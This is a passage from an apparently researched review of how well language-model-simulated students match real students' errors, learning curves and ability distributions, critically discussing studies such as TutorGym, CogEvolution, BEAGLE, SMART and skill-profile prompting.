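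Keramati and colleagues matched each simulated program to the most similar student program and counted the edits needed to turn the structure of one into the other. The average ranged from 16 edits for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1, each under its best prompting method, to 101 for GPT-5 under its worst. The gap was generally larger on exercises with more attempts. The researchers do not report how far a typical student's program is from the nearest one by another student, so it is hard to tell whether 16 edits is close.

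Two annotators then examined 401 programs, 205 by students and 196 by Claude, without knowing who had written them. They took 84% of Claude's programs for student work. The paper doesn't report what share of the real student programs they took for student work, so the 84% figure doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart. They could not if that share was also 84%, but they could to some extent if it was close to 100%.

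The annotators also rated how authentic each error looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' own errors only 3.78. The mix of errors helps explain how a simulation could look more real than the real thing:

| Main error | Students | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as being off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
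| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Endless loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Claude mostly made textbook mistakes. About a third of its errors would have to move to another category to match the students' mix. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which limited each program to a single error, while the "other" category includes real programs with several faults. The comparison still gives reason not to use expert ratings of plausibility as a measure of fidelity. The annotators gave higher ratings to errors that looked like a single, recognisable misconception, but real beginners often make messier errors. Agreement is much lower on stricter tests, such as whether a model makes the same error as a particular student, as in the tutoring chats that Scarlatos and colleagues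 studied.

### Competence leakage in conversation

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* examined simulated pupils, played by OpenAI models, whose prompts spelled out their misconceptions. Teachers used them to practise drawing out a child's thinking. Raphael, a third-grader, follows the smaller-from-larger rule and must not learn borrowing during the conversation. The others are a first-grader who can add only by drawing and counting on from the first number, and a fifth-grader who insists on testing every property of a mystery powder.

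The researchers studied 130 transcripts containing 3,339 remarks by the pupils. Human annotators had marked 488 violations of the pupils' profiles. For example, a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325. Raphael correctly replied 295, but Raphael's rule gives 315.

| | Adding | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil remarks | 958 | 1,768 | 613 |
| Violations | 181 | 251 | 56 |
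| Share that showed too much knowledge | 36.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
| Share that showed too much self-awareness or learning | 7.7% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

Leakage made up most of the violations in subtraction and science, but at most 44% of those in addition. The table cannot show how common leakage is in general, because the researchers included only transcripts with at least one violation.

They then replayed cases of leakage from the subtraction and science conversations. When GPT-5.3, which simulated both pupils, was given only the teacher's question, it violated the profile again in 62% of the subtraction cases and 22% of the science cases. With the original conversation included, the rates rose to about 90% and 37–47%. These rates are high partly because the cases were GPT-5.3's own failures, but the increase suggests that the usual method of testing a simulator with isolated questions underestimates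 how much it will leak in a lesson.

More capable models generally leaked less, whereas in the test-score studies stronger models were worse at simulating students. The results may differ because Raphael's prompt contains an explicit rule to follow and "act as an average student" does not. In conversation, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more with high reasoning effort than with none.

### Describing the mistake in the prompt

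The same transcripts also offer some support for naming a misconception. About 85% of the pupils' remarks contained no violation, even though the conversations were selected for having at least one, but many of those remarks would not have tested the profile.

Other researchers report clearer successes. Keramati and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacNeil and colleagues in which GPT-4 produced a realistic mix of programming bugs when the prompt described common errors and how often students make them. Without that information, the mix was implausible. *Take Out Your Calculators* cites 2024 work by Lu and Wang in which GPT-4 received profiles of what individual students knew. Its answers fitted the profiles, and the questions that were hard for it were largely those that were hard for real students.

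These results show that a model can produce human-like mistakes when it is told which ones to make. That is useful for rehearsing a lesson or checking how a tutor handles a familiar error, but less useful for predicting mistakes, because a prompt that lists error frequencies already contains much of what the simulation is meant to predict. No such frequencies exist for a new question, so the developer has to collect them from students or derive the wrong answers from a known false rule. In column subtraction, for example, one such rule determines the answer to every question. Yuan and colleagues note that misconceptions in maths and programming follow well-defined patterns, whereas in writing and discussion a simulator would have to reproduce a student's way of arguing.

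## Whether simulated students learn at a human pace

Test scores and wrong answers describe students at one moment, but a tutor is supposed to help students improve over time. Simulated students that stand in for a tutor's real students therefore also have to improve where real students do, by about as much and for the same reasons.

### The direct test

Koedinger and colleagues set out the direct test in 2015. A researcher puts a simulated class through the same tutoring program as a real class, logs every answer, and compares the two sets of logs. Fitting BKT to both sets gives four numbers per skill for each class, and each number can reveal a different fault:

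| Parameter | What it suggests if it is too high in the simulated class |
|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | The model already has a skill that it is supposed to lack |
| Learning rate | One exercise or hint does the work of several |
| Guess | The model's own knowledge shows through now and then |
| Slip | The model keeps making errors after it has supposedly learned |

The researcher would also compare the shapes of the two learning curves, because a class that improves steadily and one that improves suddenly can start and finish at the same error rates.

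No published study appears to have run this full test with a language model by fitting BKT to human and simulated answers and comparing the parameters. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues describe systems that combine language models with knowledge tracing, but developers evaluate these on how well they predict whether a student's next answer will be right, which is a different task from producing the answer.

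*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) came closest. The researchers connected GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 to tutoring programs covering 30 topics, which 192 human learners had used. Whenever a model attempted a step, the tutor marked it right or wrong, and the researchers added the step and its mark to the model's prompt as an example. Over 3 to 10 problems per topic, they found the models' average error rates "qualitatively quite similar" to the human average.

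They compared the curves by eye, after averaging over every skill in all 30 topics. They also set the number of problems in each topic to the largest number that more than four learners had solved, so the end of the human curve may be based on as few as five people per topic.

Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that the models learned new maths. They suspect the examples mainly showed the models where to enter answers and in what order. In a separate test without this accumulated practice, GPT-4o produced a correct next step in these tutors 71% of the time and Haiku 50%, even though such models do much better on maths tests that ask only for a final answer. The models' learning curves could therefore resemble those of people learning a skill even if the models were only learning how to fill in a form.

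### Simulated students that learn rules

Zhang and MacLellan took the direct test further in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, with simulated students that are not language models. They used the Apprentice Learner, a program that, much like SimStudent, works out rules from worked examples and feedback. Thirty simulated students each solved 240 fraction problems. Zhang and MacLellan fitted BKT to the simulated students' answers and to records of real students working on fractions, then compared the parameters for 14 skills.

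The learning rates correlated at about 0.65, but with only 14 skills, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Guess and slip rates showed no notable correlation. Initial knowledge was near zero throughout because the simulated students started with no knowledge of fractions.

Zhang and MacLellan conclude that their simulated students learn at a similar rate to real ones. But the correlation shows only that the two groups tended to learn the same skills quickly. The correlation would be the same if the simulated students learned everything twice as fast.

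The simulation was still useful for finding a bug, a task that did not require the simulated students to be very humanlike. The tutor marked skills as mastered while error rates were high, and Zhang and MacLellan traced the problem to a mistake in their BKT program that nobody had noticed in two years of summer-school workshops.

Koedinger and colleagues describe an indirect test, which checks whether a simulated student divides a subject into the same skills as real students. In algebra, SimStudent learned one rule for the last step of 3x = 12 and another for −x = 12, where the coefficient of −1 is not written. The experts who had listed the skills by hand treated these as one skill, but real students made far more errors on the second. SimStudent's divisions predicted human learning curves slightly better than the experts' in three of four subjects and worse in the fourth, fraction addition.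 The test can show that two tasks require different skills, but not which is harder or how much longer it takes to learn.

### How uniform human learning rates are

In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues published *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analysed 1.3 million student interactions, according to *The Mathematics of Growth Mindset*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America. Their 27 data sets ranged from elementary school to college. Students differed greatly in where they started but very little in how fast they improved.

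Young (2024) reports that weaker students began at about 55% correct and stronger ones at about 75%, and that each practice opportunity added roughly 2.5 percentage points. The weaker students needed about 13 opportunities to reach mastery, and the stronger ones needed about 4.

Simpson and colleagues first reran the analysis on five of the original data sets, with almost identical results, and then extended it to the MATHia users. Learning rates varied more on some topics than on others. For the area of composite figures, their estimates imply that a student at the 75th percentile learned only about 4% faster per opportunity than one at the 25th. For quadrilaterals and parallelograms, the difference was about 30%.

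In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak objects to how the original study measured learning. Students received some instruction before the practice problems, and the model counts whatever they learned from it as part of their starting level. One student may understand the lesson at once and need three problems, while another follows little of it and needs twelve, yet both can have the same measured learning rate.

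This objection matters because many simulated students are meant to test explanations. Even if students gain equally from practice, they may not benefit equally from being told something. A fair comparison would also give the simulated class the same lesson that the real students had before the first exercise. Otherwise, the two groups' starting levels would not be comparable.

Simulated students could also have uniform learning rates simply because they are nearly identical, but they would then lack the wide range of starting levels seen in real students.

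### Predicting a student's next message

Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated and real students in tutoring chats on seven measures, including learning. Their processed data set held 1,911 real conversations about middle-school maths problems on Eedi. They trained two small Llama models on 1,147 of the conversations, used 382 to adjust the settings and tested on the remaining 382. They compared the Llama models with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which received various prompts but no extra training.

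The table gives the range of scores for each approach, with higher scores meaning a closer match to the real student. The last column is for prompts that included a summary of the student's behaviour in the same conversation.

| Measure | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Prompted with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of message, such as an answer or a question | 0.50–0.58 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.51 |
| Right or wrong when the real student was | 0.59–0.60 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.68 |
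| Same error | 0.01–0.03 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.19 |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge | 0.81–0.84 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55–0.60 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.60 |
| Shared wording | 0.16–0.22 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of the tutor's real next message | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Prompted models matched or beat fine-tuned ones on only one measure, whether the answer was right or wrong. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to the prompted models' tendency to answer correctly, since most of the real answers were also correct. Fine-tuning showed little advantage when three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths judged a sample of 190 turns. They found a match in 64% of cases for a fine-tuned model and 61% for a prompted one.

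Agreement on specific errors was very low for every method. The human judges' figures were similar, at 6% for the fine-tuned model, 4% for the prompted one and 24% with the summary.

The scores for knowledge change look much better, but the scoring method probably raises them. Scarlatos and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate a student's mastery of each skill from a conversation. They sorted the changes in these estimates from one turn to the next into five equal-sized groups, from the largest fall to the largest rise, and scored how close the simulated student's group was to the real student's. A simulator that always landed in the middle group would score 0.70. The model that estimates mastery also takes the whole conversation so far as input, which is identical for both students except for the latest message. This probably raises the scores further.

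The measure may also reflect writing style. The prompt with the summary best matched right and wrong answers and specific errors, but it had the lowest score for knowledge change. When Scarlatos and colleagues trained a model to match correctness alone, its knowledge score fell slightly. One possible reason is that the estimating model learned from real students' short messages and responds to a reply's wording as well as its content. The human judges did not check this measure because Scarlatos and colleagues considered it too subjective.

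None of the seven measures tracks a simulated student over time. At each turn, the researchers replaced the simulated student's earlier messages with what the real student had written. A simulator that improves much too fast could still score well, because each reply starts from the real student's messages up to that point.

### Changing an answer for the right reason

A simulated student should respond differently to a tutor's feedback depending on whether it is relevant to the student's mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model played a student who had given a particular wrong answer, such as 182 − 125 = 63, which comes from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

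The model then received targeted feedback, which in this case explained borrowing, misaligned feedback about a different misconception from the same area of maths, or generic feedback that said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the correct answer and calculated what they call the Selective Flip Score:

selectivity = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Here F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates of switching after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who corrects the answer only after targeted feedback scores 1, and one who responds equally to all three scores 0. These are some of the results on Malrule, a set of arithmetic problems built from known error patterns:

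| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3, 80B, with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Scores on questions from Eedi were similar. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning made little difference, and no model scored above 0.14 in any of these tests.

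If a tutor misdiagnosed every student, 94% of GPT-OSS's simulated students would still correct their answers, compared with 96% if it diagnosed every student correctly. A developer who judges tutors by corrected answers would therefore rate the two tutors almost equally, even though the first one's help was irrelevant.

In one example, Qwen3 with reasoning received misaligned feedback but justified its new answer with a fact about absolute values that appeared only in the targeted feedback. This supports the earlier suggestion that the models simply solve the problem again. Models that were better at correcting themselves after generic feedback were also less selective.

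The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so a model might have failed because it couldn't identify the misconception it was meant to simulate. A follow-up experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers had the models explain their wrong answer before receiving any feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the intended misconception, then abandoned it as soon as they received feedback.

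The study has no human scores for comparison. Real students would probably score below 1, because some wrong answers are slips that students can fix after hearing "try again", and even irrelevant feedback may lead them to recheck their work. But a correction rate of 93% after generic feedback is hard to reconcile with a real misconception, since a child who misunderstands borrowing, for example, would usually need more help than that to fix an answer.

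Training can make models more selective. The researchers fine-tuned two models on examples of students who corrected their answer after targeted feedback but otherwise kept it, asked questions or argued back. Selectivity rose by 0.56 on Malrule and 0.25 on Eedi for Qwen3 4B, and by 0.45 and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained on one set of problems also improved on the other. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the selectivity score raised selectivity further, although on Eedi it also made Llama more willing to accept misaligned feedback.

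GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, following the researchers' rules for how a student with a misconception should respond. The trained models may therefore simulate students who are too stubborn or too selective. Checking this would require records of how real students respond to the three kinds of feedback.

### Learning curves by design

Some developers add a separate mechanism that changes what the simulated student knows after each exercise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CogEvolution*, report the best match to a human learning curve. They measured the match by R², which is 1 when the simulated curve coincides with the human one:

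| Simulator | R² |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B with a persona | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a persona and reasoning | 0.61 |
| PEERS, which combines BKT with a language model | 0.78 |
| CogEvolution | 0.92 |

Zhang and colleagues say the human curve comes from six months of real data they collected from 1,245 eighth-graders, and that it "strictly follows" the power law of practice over 100 opportunities. Averages from real classes scatter around any smooth curve, and the power law is disputed, so the plotted curve has probably been smoothed or fitted.

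The paper also defines R² in two ways, one comparing the simulated curve with a power function and the other comparing it directly with the human curve. Under the second definition, a completely flat curve would score zero or less. Zhang and colleagues describe the persona-prompted models as "nearly flat", with an R² of 0.45. A curve that fell a quarter as far as the human one could score 0.44, but only if its average error rate exactly matched the human average.

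CogEvolution's own curve owes a great deal to its design. After each exercise, a language model proposes several new states of understanding. The program picks one that is close to the student's current knowledge and moves the student towards it:

new knowledge = old knowledge + step × (chosen state − old knowledge)

The step depends on a value assigned to each level of engagement and is larger when the student is more actively engaged. With a constant chosen state and a step below 1, this rule alone would produce fast improvement that gradually slows. When Zhang and colleagues removed the update mechanism, R² fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The simulator's inputs also come from the students' logs, including classifications of their mistakes, so they may contain information about the human curve. The close fit shows that designers can build a simulator with a realistic average curve, but it is weak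 evidence that the simulator would predict how students learn something new.

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) also builds learning into its simulator, which imitates beginners writing Python programs for physics problems. A statistical model fitted to nine recorded sessions determines when the simulated student plans, writes code or debugs. BKT tracks which concepts the student may use. One call to a language model makes the plan and a separate call writes the code, so the second call cannot easily correct a flawed plan.

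BEAGLE's simulated students succeed less easily than ordinary prompted models. A model given a plain prompt solved the main task every time, in about six steps, while BEAGLE solved it in 10% of runs within a limit of 30 steps. BEAGLE's mix of writing and debugging code was also closer to that of real students, although the human data came from only 23 sessions.

Wang and colleagues then asked 71 people to tell real recordings from simulated ones. The participants were right 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They labelled 62% of the real recordings as real, but also 57% of the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the simulated recordings look authentic, but people can find a recording convincing without knowing how fast the student should have learned.

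The evidence on repeated errors is weaker. BEAGLE's simulated students repeated the same type of error at a rate of 86%, compared with 8% under the plain prompt. Wang and colleagues consider 86% realistic because it lies between the plain prompt's rate and the 92% rate of a version of SimStudent. Both of those rates come from simulators, so they don't show how often real beginners repeat their errors.

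BEAGLE's learning parameters are assumptions too. Wang and colleagues took them from earlier work: 0.10 for initial knowledge, 0.25 for the learning rate, 0.05 for slips and 0.20 for guesses. Removing BKT did not worsen the match to real students' behaviour, so the match is not evidence for these values.

Another problem with using BKT this way is that its estimate of mastery describes what a tutor should believe about a student, but BEAGLE feeds it back into the prompt, where it determines what the simulated student knows. A right answer raises the estimate because it is evidence of knowledge the student may already have had. The prompt treats a skill as unknown below 0.3 and as mastered from 0.7. Starting at 0.10, two right answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.51 and then 0.87, even if both were lucky guesses. If a student keeps failing, the estimate never rises above about 0.27, so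 the skill stays unknown. In BKT's model of learning, however, a student without the skill has the same 25% chance of acquiring it at each opportunity, whether the answer was right or wrong.

### What lasts beyond the conversation

In most of these simulators, the language model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay fixed during a lesson. A tutor's explanation can affect later replies only because it becomes part of the prompt. Weitekamp and colleagues point out that this is arguably not learning, since it leaves no permanent change in the model.

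The text can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. It can supply new information, such as the layout of a form, or a worked example to copy. It can also lead the model to drop its role. A model can already borrow in subtraction when it plays a student who cannot, so its "learning rate" may measure how quickly it stops playing that student.

How much a simulated student remembers after the conversation depends on what the developer saves. A student restarted with an empty prompt has forgotten the whole lesson, while one whose prompt includes a full transcript still has access to every word, however many weeks have supposedly passed. Real students fall somewhere in between, and they forget some things sooner than others. Weitekamp and colleagues deleted the oldest examples when the prompt exceeded 50,000 characters, which produces a kind of forgetting that depends on the amount of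 text rather than on time.

Developers can program forgetting. *The Imperfect Learner* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated primary-school science pupil with a mastery score for each concept. At each update, the program multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds at most 0.25 for what the pupil has just demonstrated. With no new practice, a score would halve after about 14 updates. The program counts learning episodes, not days, so a summer holiday without lessons would cause no forgetting.

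Liu and colleagues chose these rates themselves and judged the results against the American science curriculum, which sets out what pupils should know in each grade. Real pupils often know less than the curriculum expects, or remember different parts of it. To check retention, researchers would need to test real and simulated pupils again several weeks after the same lessons. Comparing parameters from standard BKT would not be enough, because that model leaves out forgetting.

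## Methods for fitting simulators to human data

Persona prompts rarely make a simulated student match real students in ability or in the mistakes they make, so several research groups have changed the simulator itself and measured whether its answers move closer to people's. Some methods use no human answers, while others need millions.

### Limiting what a simulated reader remembers

After a pilot in which every model scored far above the Norwegian pupils, Balog and Bakken built a simulator that answers questions without access to the text. The model first reads the text and writes down at most C short facts from it. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers the question from those facts alone. The capacity C represents working memory, the small store in which a reader holds earlier sentences while reading later ones.

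Two reading strategies were tried. A single-pass reader picks four facts before seeing any question, while a scanning reader sees the question first and picks two facts that seem relevant to it. These numbers come from psychology rather than from the pupils' answers. According to memory research, adults can hold about four items in mind, and ten-year-olds can hold that many or fewer.

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, in that order. A lower Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) means a closer match in scores, and the last column is the rank correlation between simulated and real question difficulty.

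| Simulator | Points from pupils' average | JSD | Difficulty ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 27.9, 28.5 | 0.679, 0.713 | 0.18, 0.22 |
| Persona told to get about two-thirds right | 27.7, 7.3 | 0.661, 0.106 | 0.21, 0.32 |
| Persona prompt, with random errors added | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.102, 0.093 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Single-pass reader, four facts | 3.7, 3.1 | 0.093, 0.086 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Scanning reader, two facts | 23.8, 23.8 | 0.475, 0.470 | 0.30, 0.30 |
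| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.32 |
| Other half of the real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.85 |

The single-pass reader removes most of the level error. These two models came within 4 points of the pupils' average, and the other four that Balog and Bakken tested came within 9 to 13 points. The single-pass reader's JSD is still about 15 times the noise floor, which is the JSD between two halves of the real pupils.

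Adding random errors until the average is right does nearly as well on JSD, but most of the resulting spread in scores comes from luck, as it does with guessing. The single-pass reader's similar JSD is therefore weak evidence that its pupils differ in ability as real ones do. They all remember four facts, so nothing in the design would make them differ. A developer could vary the capacity from pupil to pupil, but choosing a realistic mix would require human data.

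The single-pass reader has two advantages over random errors: it came close to the right average without using the pupils' scores, and its errors depend partly on the question. When Balog and Bakken grouped the questions by difficulty, its success rates were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for random errors and 3 for the other half of the pupils. But it ranked individual questions slightly worse than random guessing did. For Gemini, stating the desired accuracy in the prompt gave almost as good a JSD and a slightly better ranking, though Llama did not follow the same instruction.

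It is also unclear whether the simulator works because it resembles a child's memory. When the model listed twelve facts and the program kept four at random, the results were about as good as when the model chose the four most important ones. With the single-pass reader, Llama was off by only 2 points on questions that ask pupils to find information, but by 17 on questions that ask them to interpret the text or reflect on it. A realistic memory limit should help most with the second kind of question, which often requires combining several facts. Balog and Bakken claim only that restricting the amount of information improves the match. Their model selects facts expertly and paraphrases them accurately, whereas a child may miss the point or remember it wrongly.

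### Giving each student a list of skills

Zhou and colleagues made their simulated students differ by design. Their method, cognitive diagnostic profiling, has six steps:

1. Experts list the skills that the test requires. The 15 fraction problems need five: basic fraction subtraction, simplifying, separating the whole number from the fraction, borrowing from the whole number, and converting a whole number to a fraction.
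2. Each simulated student either has or lacks each skill, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles.
3. The program turns a profile into text. For a student who hasn't mastered borrowing, the prompt explains that the student makes systematic errors in problems that need it.
4. The researcher decides how many students get each profile.
5. A language model, in the role of an experienced teacher, predicts the exact answers that this student would write.
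6. The researcher scores the answers and fits an IRT model to them.

The study compared three conditions, each with 536 simulated students to match the 536 real ones. In the baseline condition, the prompt had no profile. In the uniform condition, every profile was equally likely. In the weighted condition, profiles were as common as they appeared to be among the real students.

Each cell below gives the mean ability, the standard deviation and the overlap with the real students' distribution. A perfect match would be 0, 1 and 1.

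| Model | No profile | Uniform profiles | Weighted profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 0.75, 0.96, 0.52 | −0.56, 0.87, 0.77 | 0.08, 1.19, 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, thinking | 1.35, 0.22, 0.36 | −0.48, 0.91, 0.81 | 0.16, 1.16, 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.74, 0.03, 0.35 | −0.25, 0.61, 0.67 | 0.11, 0.80, 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 1.40, 0.17, 0.32 | 0.20, 0.85, 0.84 | 0.60, 0.86, 0.71 |
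| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.53 | −0.57, 0.52, 0.56 | −0.05, 0.82, 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122B | 0.07, 0.25, 0.40 | −0.42, 0.36, 0.51 | −0.22, 0.46, 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | −0.29, 0.27, 0.45 | −0.62, 0.31, 0.48 | −0.39, 0.46, 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.56, 0.23, 0.43 | −0.91, 0.37, 0.50 | −0.82, 0.37, 0.52 |

Profiles improved the overlap for every model, mainly by widening the spread. The uniform class was usually too weak, because most of its students had only two or three skills, while about a third of the real students seemed to have all five. Weighting corrected this for most models. The smaller models' spread stayed well below the human spread in every condition. A student simulated by the 27-billion-parameter Qwen performed only about as well as the average real student, even with all five skills in its profile.

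Weighting lowered the overlap for DeepSeek with thinking from 0.84 to 0.71. Given the same profile, its simulated students got 2.78 more of the 15 problems right than Zhou and colleagues estimated for real students. In the uniform condition, this excess partly offset the weakness of the class. When a third of the class received all five skills, the average rose to 0.60. The 0.84 overlap was therefore partly due to two opposing errors, which a comparison of overall distributions cannot reveal.

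Zhou and colleagues weighted each profile by its estimated frequency among 536 real students. They got the estimates by fitting a cognitive diagnosis model, which infers a student's skills from right and wrong answers. They then measured how well the weighted class matched the same students, so the weighted results are, as they acknowledge, an upper limit on what population information can add. A developer with a new test would have to take the weights from an earlier class or from experts, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain. The uniform results are a fairer guide, and they already show most of the improvement in overlap for the two Gemini models with thinking.

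The simulated answer sheets also varied less than the ability figures suggest. The 536 real students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 5 without profiles, 133 with uniform profiles and 56 with weighted ones, although the weighted profiles gave the better match in ability. In the weighted class, a third of the simulated students had the same answer sheet, compared with a tenth of the real students. A third of the class also had all five skills, so the model probably gave nearly all of those students a perfect score, whereas real students who have the skills sometimes slip.

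Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the simulated students' wrong answers were the ones real students give. The profiles mention systematic errors without specifying them, so the model had to invent the mistakes. The test and its data have also been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

### Letting a separate program decide what is right

A language model given a list of a student's skills may still solve problems that require skills the student lacks. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to determine whether the student succeeds, and the language model only writes the explanation.

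The program uses a "stochastic student knowledge graph". An and colleagues broke an algebra textbook into 864 short statements, such as definitions or single steps of a procedure. For each of 379 SAT algebra questions, they listed the statements needed to solve it. A simulated student has a probability of knowing each statement, and the program randomly draws which ones the student knows on a given occasion. It also adds a 5% chance of a slip on each known step.

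The student solves the question only if every required step succeeds, apart from definitions, which do not count. A near-expert who knows each step with probability 0.92 gets through one step 87% of the time and through three steps 67% of the time. For an average student with a probability of 0.60, the figures are 57% and 19%. (These figures leave out lucky guesses.)

One question is how many fewer miles a driver should travel to save $5 a week on fuel. The correct equation is (4/25)m = 5. If the program selects failure to convert units as the student's mistake, it can choose (25/4)m = 5, which inverts the rate, and instruct the model to attribute the answer to that mistake. The explanations always agreed with the program's answers.

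An and colleagues compared the knowledge graph with seven ways of prompting the same model. The prompted simulators got at least 86.5% of the questions right under every profile, including a struggling student's. With the knowledge graph, the scores were 85% for a near-expert, 58% for an average student and 44% for a struggling one.

This ordering is expected because the researchers chose the probabilities that the program applied. No real students took part, so the study cannot show whether 44% matches real students' performance. The level also depends on the program's rules, since accuracy rose by 14 to 19.5 percentage points when An and colleagues stopped counting failures on definitions.

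As a control, An and colleagues placed about the same number of errors on randomly chosen questions for each profile. Accuracy was almost identical, but the errors were distributed differently across skills. For a profile with weak foundations, the error rate was 22 percentage points higher on the skill it lacked than on its stronger ones, compared with 6 points higher in the random control. For a profile with strong basics and weak advanced knowledge, the gap was 8 points, compared with 0 in the control.

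The method helps less with simulating specific mistakes. The program picked a wrong option linked to the failed step in only 19 of 1,895 simulated answers, or about one in 40 of the wrong ones. It picked most of the other wrong options at random, so the accompanying explanations justified arbitrary choices.

The deciding program can also learn from real students. *Constructing a Question-Answering Simulator through the Distillation of LLMs* (Liu, Long and Fu, 2025) trains a small neural network on records of right and wrong answers. A language model first judges which concepts students need before others and estimates how well each student has mastered them. The network then predicts a student's next answers in sequence, treating each predicted answer as real. It is fast enough to train a system that recommends exercises, but an early mistake can affect every later prediction.

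Separating the decision from the wording can correct both level and spread if the probabilities come from real people. But a tutor's explanation then cannot change the simulated student's answer unless the developer adds a rule for how explanations change the probabilities, and that rule would need testing against human learning.

### Training on an ability scale

The next group of methods trains the language model on real students' answers. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) wanted a simulator that could answer open-ended questions at any ability they specified. They used two data sets: about 85,000 short answers by American sixth-graders to 49 reading questions, and 10,834 Java programs that 246 university students wrote for 50 exercises.

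The first of two rounds uses ordinary fine-tuning to train small Llama models to reproduce a student's answer from the question and the student's estimated ability. The second uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely.

The method uses an IRT model to choose training pairs. A real answer counts as preferred only when its score was the more likely one. Suppose a student has an ability of −1 and a question, scored right or wrong, has a difficulty of 0.5. The Rasch model gives the student an 18% chance of answering correctly. If the student got it wrong, the simulator is trained to prefer that answer to someone else's correct one. If the student got it right, there is no such pair. The actual scores allow partial credit, but the principle is the same. Leaving out surprising answers may make the simulated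 students too predictable, like the simulated respondents with low infit in Song and Hong's study.

Scarlatos and colleagues then had the simulator answer questions it had not seen in training. A second trained model scored the answers, and an IRT model estimated each question's difficulty from the scores. In the table, alignment is the rank correlation between the ability given in the prompt and the answer's score. The other columns compare the simulated and real difficulties of the new questions for the larger of two Llama models (3 billion parameters).

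| Method | Reading: alignment | Reading: rank correlation | Reading: RMSE | Java: alignment | Java: rank correlation | Java: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| SMART | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Best result without simulation | – | 0.52 | 0.68 | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |

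Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement in estimated difficulty. The preference round greatly raised alignment, but with this model SMART beat plain fine-tuning on only half of the difficulty measures. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it beat plain fine-tuning on all of them. Each test set had only about ten questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

Alignment can also be too high to be humanlike. Under the Rasch model, in a class whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1, ability correlates at only about 0.4 with the score on a single right-or-wrong question of average difficulty. A simulator with much higher alignment could be too predictable. Scarlatos and colleagues compare their simulators' alignment with one another, so it is unclear how real students would score on this measure.

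The reading ability estimates are also less informative than they look. The 85,000 answers came from about 63,000 students, so most students answered only one question. Their estimated ability mainly reflects the score on that one answer, and a simulator can achieve high alignment by learning which ability values go with good answers. The Java ability estimates are more reliable because each student attempted about 44 exercises.

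Some of SMART's errors are the opposite of competence leakage. On reading questions that ask for a main idea, even its most able simulated students tended to list facts from the passage instead. They earned only partial credit, which made the questions seem harder than they are. A model this small may be unable to simulate a strong student.

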